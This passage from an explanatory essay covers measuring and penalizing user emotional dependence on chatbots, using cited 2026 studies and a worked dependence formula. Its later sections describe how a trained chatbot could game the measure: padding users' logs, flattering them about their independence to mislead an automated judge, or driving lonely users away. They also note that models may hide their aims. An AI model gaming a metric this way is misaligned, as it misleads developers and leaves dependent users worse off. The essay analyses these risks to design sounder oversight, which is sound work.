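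A developer could also apply the penalty after training. The chatbot could write several replies to each message, and a separate program could send the one with the best score after the penalty. This would restrain a habit that involves no planning by the chatbot, but only if at least one reply lacked it. The developer could also subtract a penalty when comparing two versions in an A/B test. It would then need to know only which version's users became more dependent, without tracing the dependence to particular replies.

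The base part of a graded penalty belongs in training, where it can change a model's habits. The part that depends on evidence of deliberate cultivation is safer to apply when deciding whether to release a model, because that puts less pressure on models to hide their aims.

### Measuring dependence over weeks

A training penalty works only if someone can measure what it penalizes. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that current reinforcement learning for language models is based on people's immediate preferences and doesn't account for how those preferences change over time. They propose turning long-term measurements of users into training feedback.

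Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, offer a formula for emotional support. They count the occasions on which a person has to deal with difficult feelings, and calculate the share that the person takes to the chatbot:

*dependence = occasions taken to the chatbot / all occasions*

The other occasions are those the person handles alone or with other people. If the lonely man is upset ten times in a week and turns to the chatbot six times, to his sister once and to nobody three times, his dependence is 60%. Training would subtract λ × (dependence − limit) from the chatbot's score. With a limit of 50% and a λ of 0.5, the chatbot loses 0.05 points. The full proposal also sets minimum levels for people's autonomy and sense of connection to others, and calls for interpreting the dependence figure together with whether the person can still cope.

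Wang, Young and colleagues say that developers could use the formula only once the measurements it needs exist. In a sample of 91 papers on emotional dialogue and related systems, they found none that measured users' own capabilities or followed users over time, though they read only titles and abstracts. They also want measurements from periods when people aren't using the system, because only those can show whether someone has kept an ability or merely performs well with its help.

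Each way of collecting such data has drawbacks. According to Mitchell and colleagues, randomized trials can show causes, but they usually last only weeks, people drop out, and participants may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but can't by themselves show what caused a change. Simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal harms that are absent from their training data.

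Developers could still use simulated users to avoid weeks of waiting. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce one-sided attachments, a scripted user first lets the chatbot decide small matters, then asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally has trouble deciding anything without it. A developer could penalize replies that encourage this progression. But the script makes the user grow dependent, so the benchmark tests how a chatbot responds to dependence, not how much dependence it causes.

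Penalizing hours of use instead might punish a chatbot for attracting people who are already struggling, since they may use it more. Developers may still be tempted to count hours because they already have the data. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that a system's behavior, people's use of it and its effects on them are not interchangeable measures. It notes that, according to the updated report on the four-week ChatGPT trial, the conditions researchers assigned had no significant effect.

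### Who measures, and how the measure could fail

The company that runs the chatbot is the obvious choice to measure dependence because companies hold most of the data on long-term use. But it could get a low reading by choosing a short follow-up period, a generous limit or a sample of contented users. An independent evaluator would have less reason to do this but would need access to months of private conversations, some about people's worst moments. Wang, Young and colleagues recommend getting explicit consent, collecting as little data as possible and letting users control the follow-up.

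Training would also favor chatbots that score better on the measure without reducing dependence, even if nobody meant to cheat. If the man reports how often he was upset, a chatbot that encourages him to record ten minor irritations he dealt with alone would lower his measured dependence from 6 in 10 to 6 in 20, although he relies on it exactly as before. If the developer uses a questionnaire, training may favor a chatbot that often tells people how independent they are. Sharma and colleagues found that phrases like that misled an automated judge. A chatbot could even improve its average by being so unhelpful to lonely people that they leave, because the developer would no longer measure them.

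Measurement errors can also make the systems that most need a penalty look better than they are. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated their recommenders with a learned model of users instead of the true simulation, one unpenalized recommender scored 7.17, though its true score was 3.36. The penalized one scored 15.15, close to its true score of 15.52. The ranking was still correct, but the estimate missed much of the harm. A developer that used such estimates to set the size of a penalty would set it too low.

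A measure of dependence is harder to game if the developer keeps it out of training and uses it only to check the measure used in training. The most direct check would be to ask randomly chosen volunteers to go without the chatbot for a week and see how they manage. Asking people whether they could cope without it would be less reliable, because a chatbot can more easily teach them to say yes than make them able to cope. But a week without the chatbot could do real harm to the people who depend on it most, and a study that left them out for that reason would underestimate dependence.
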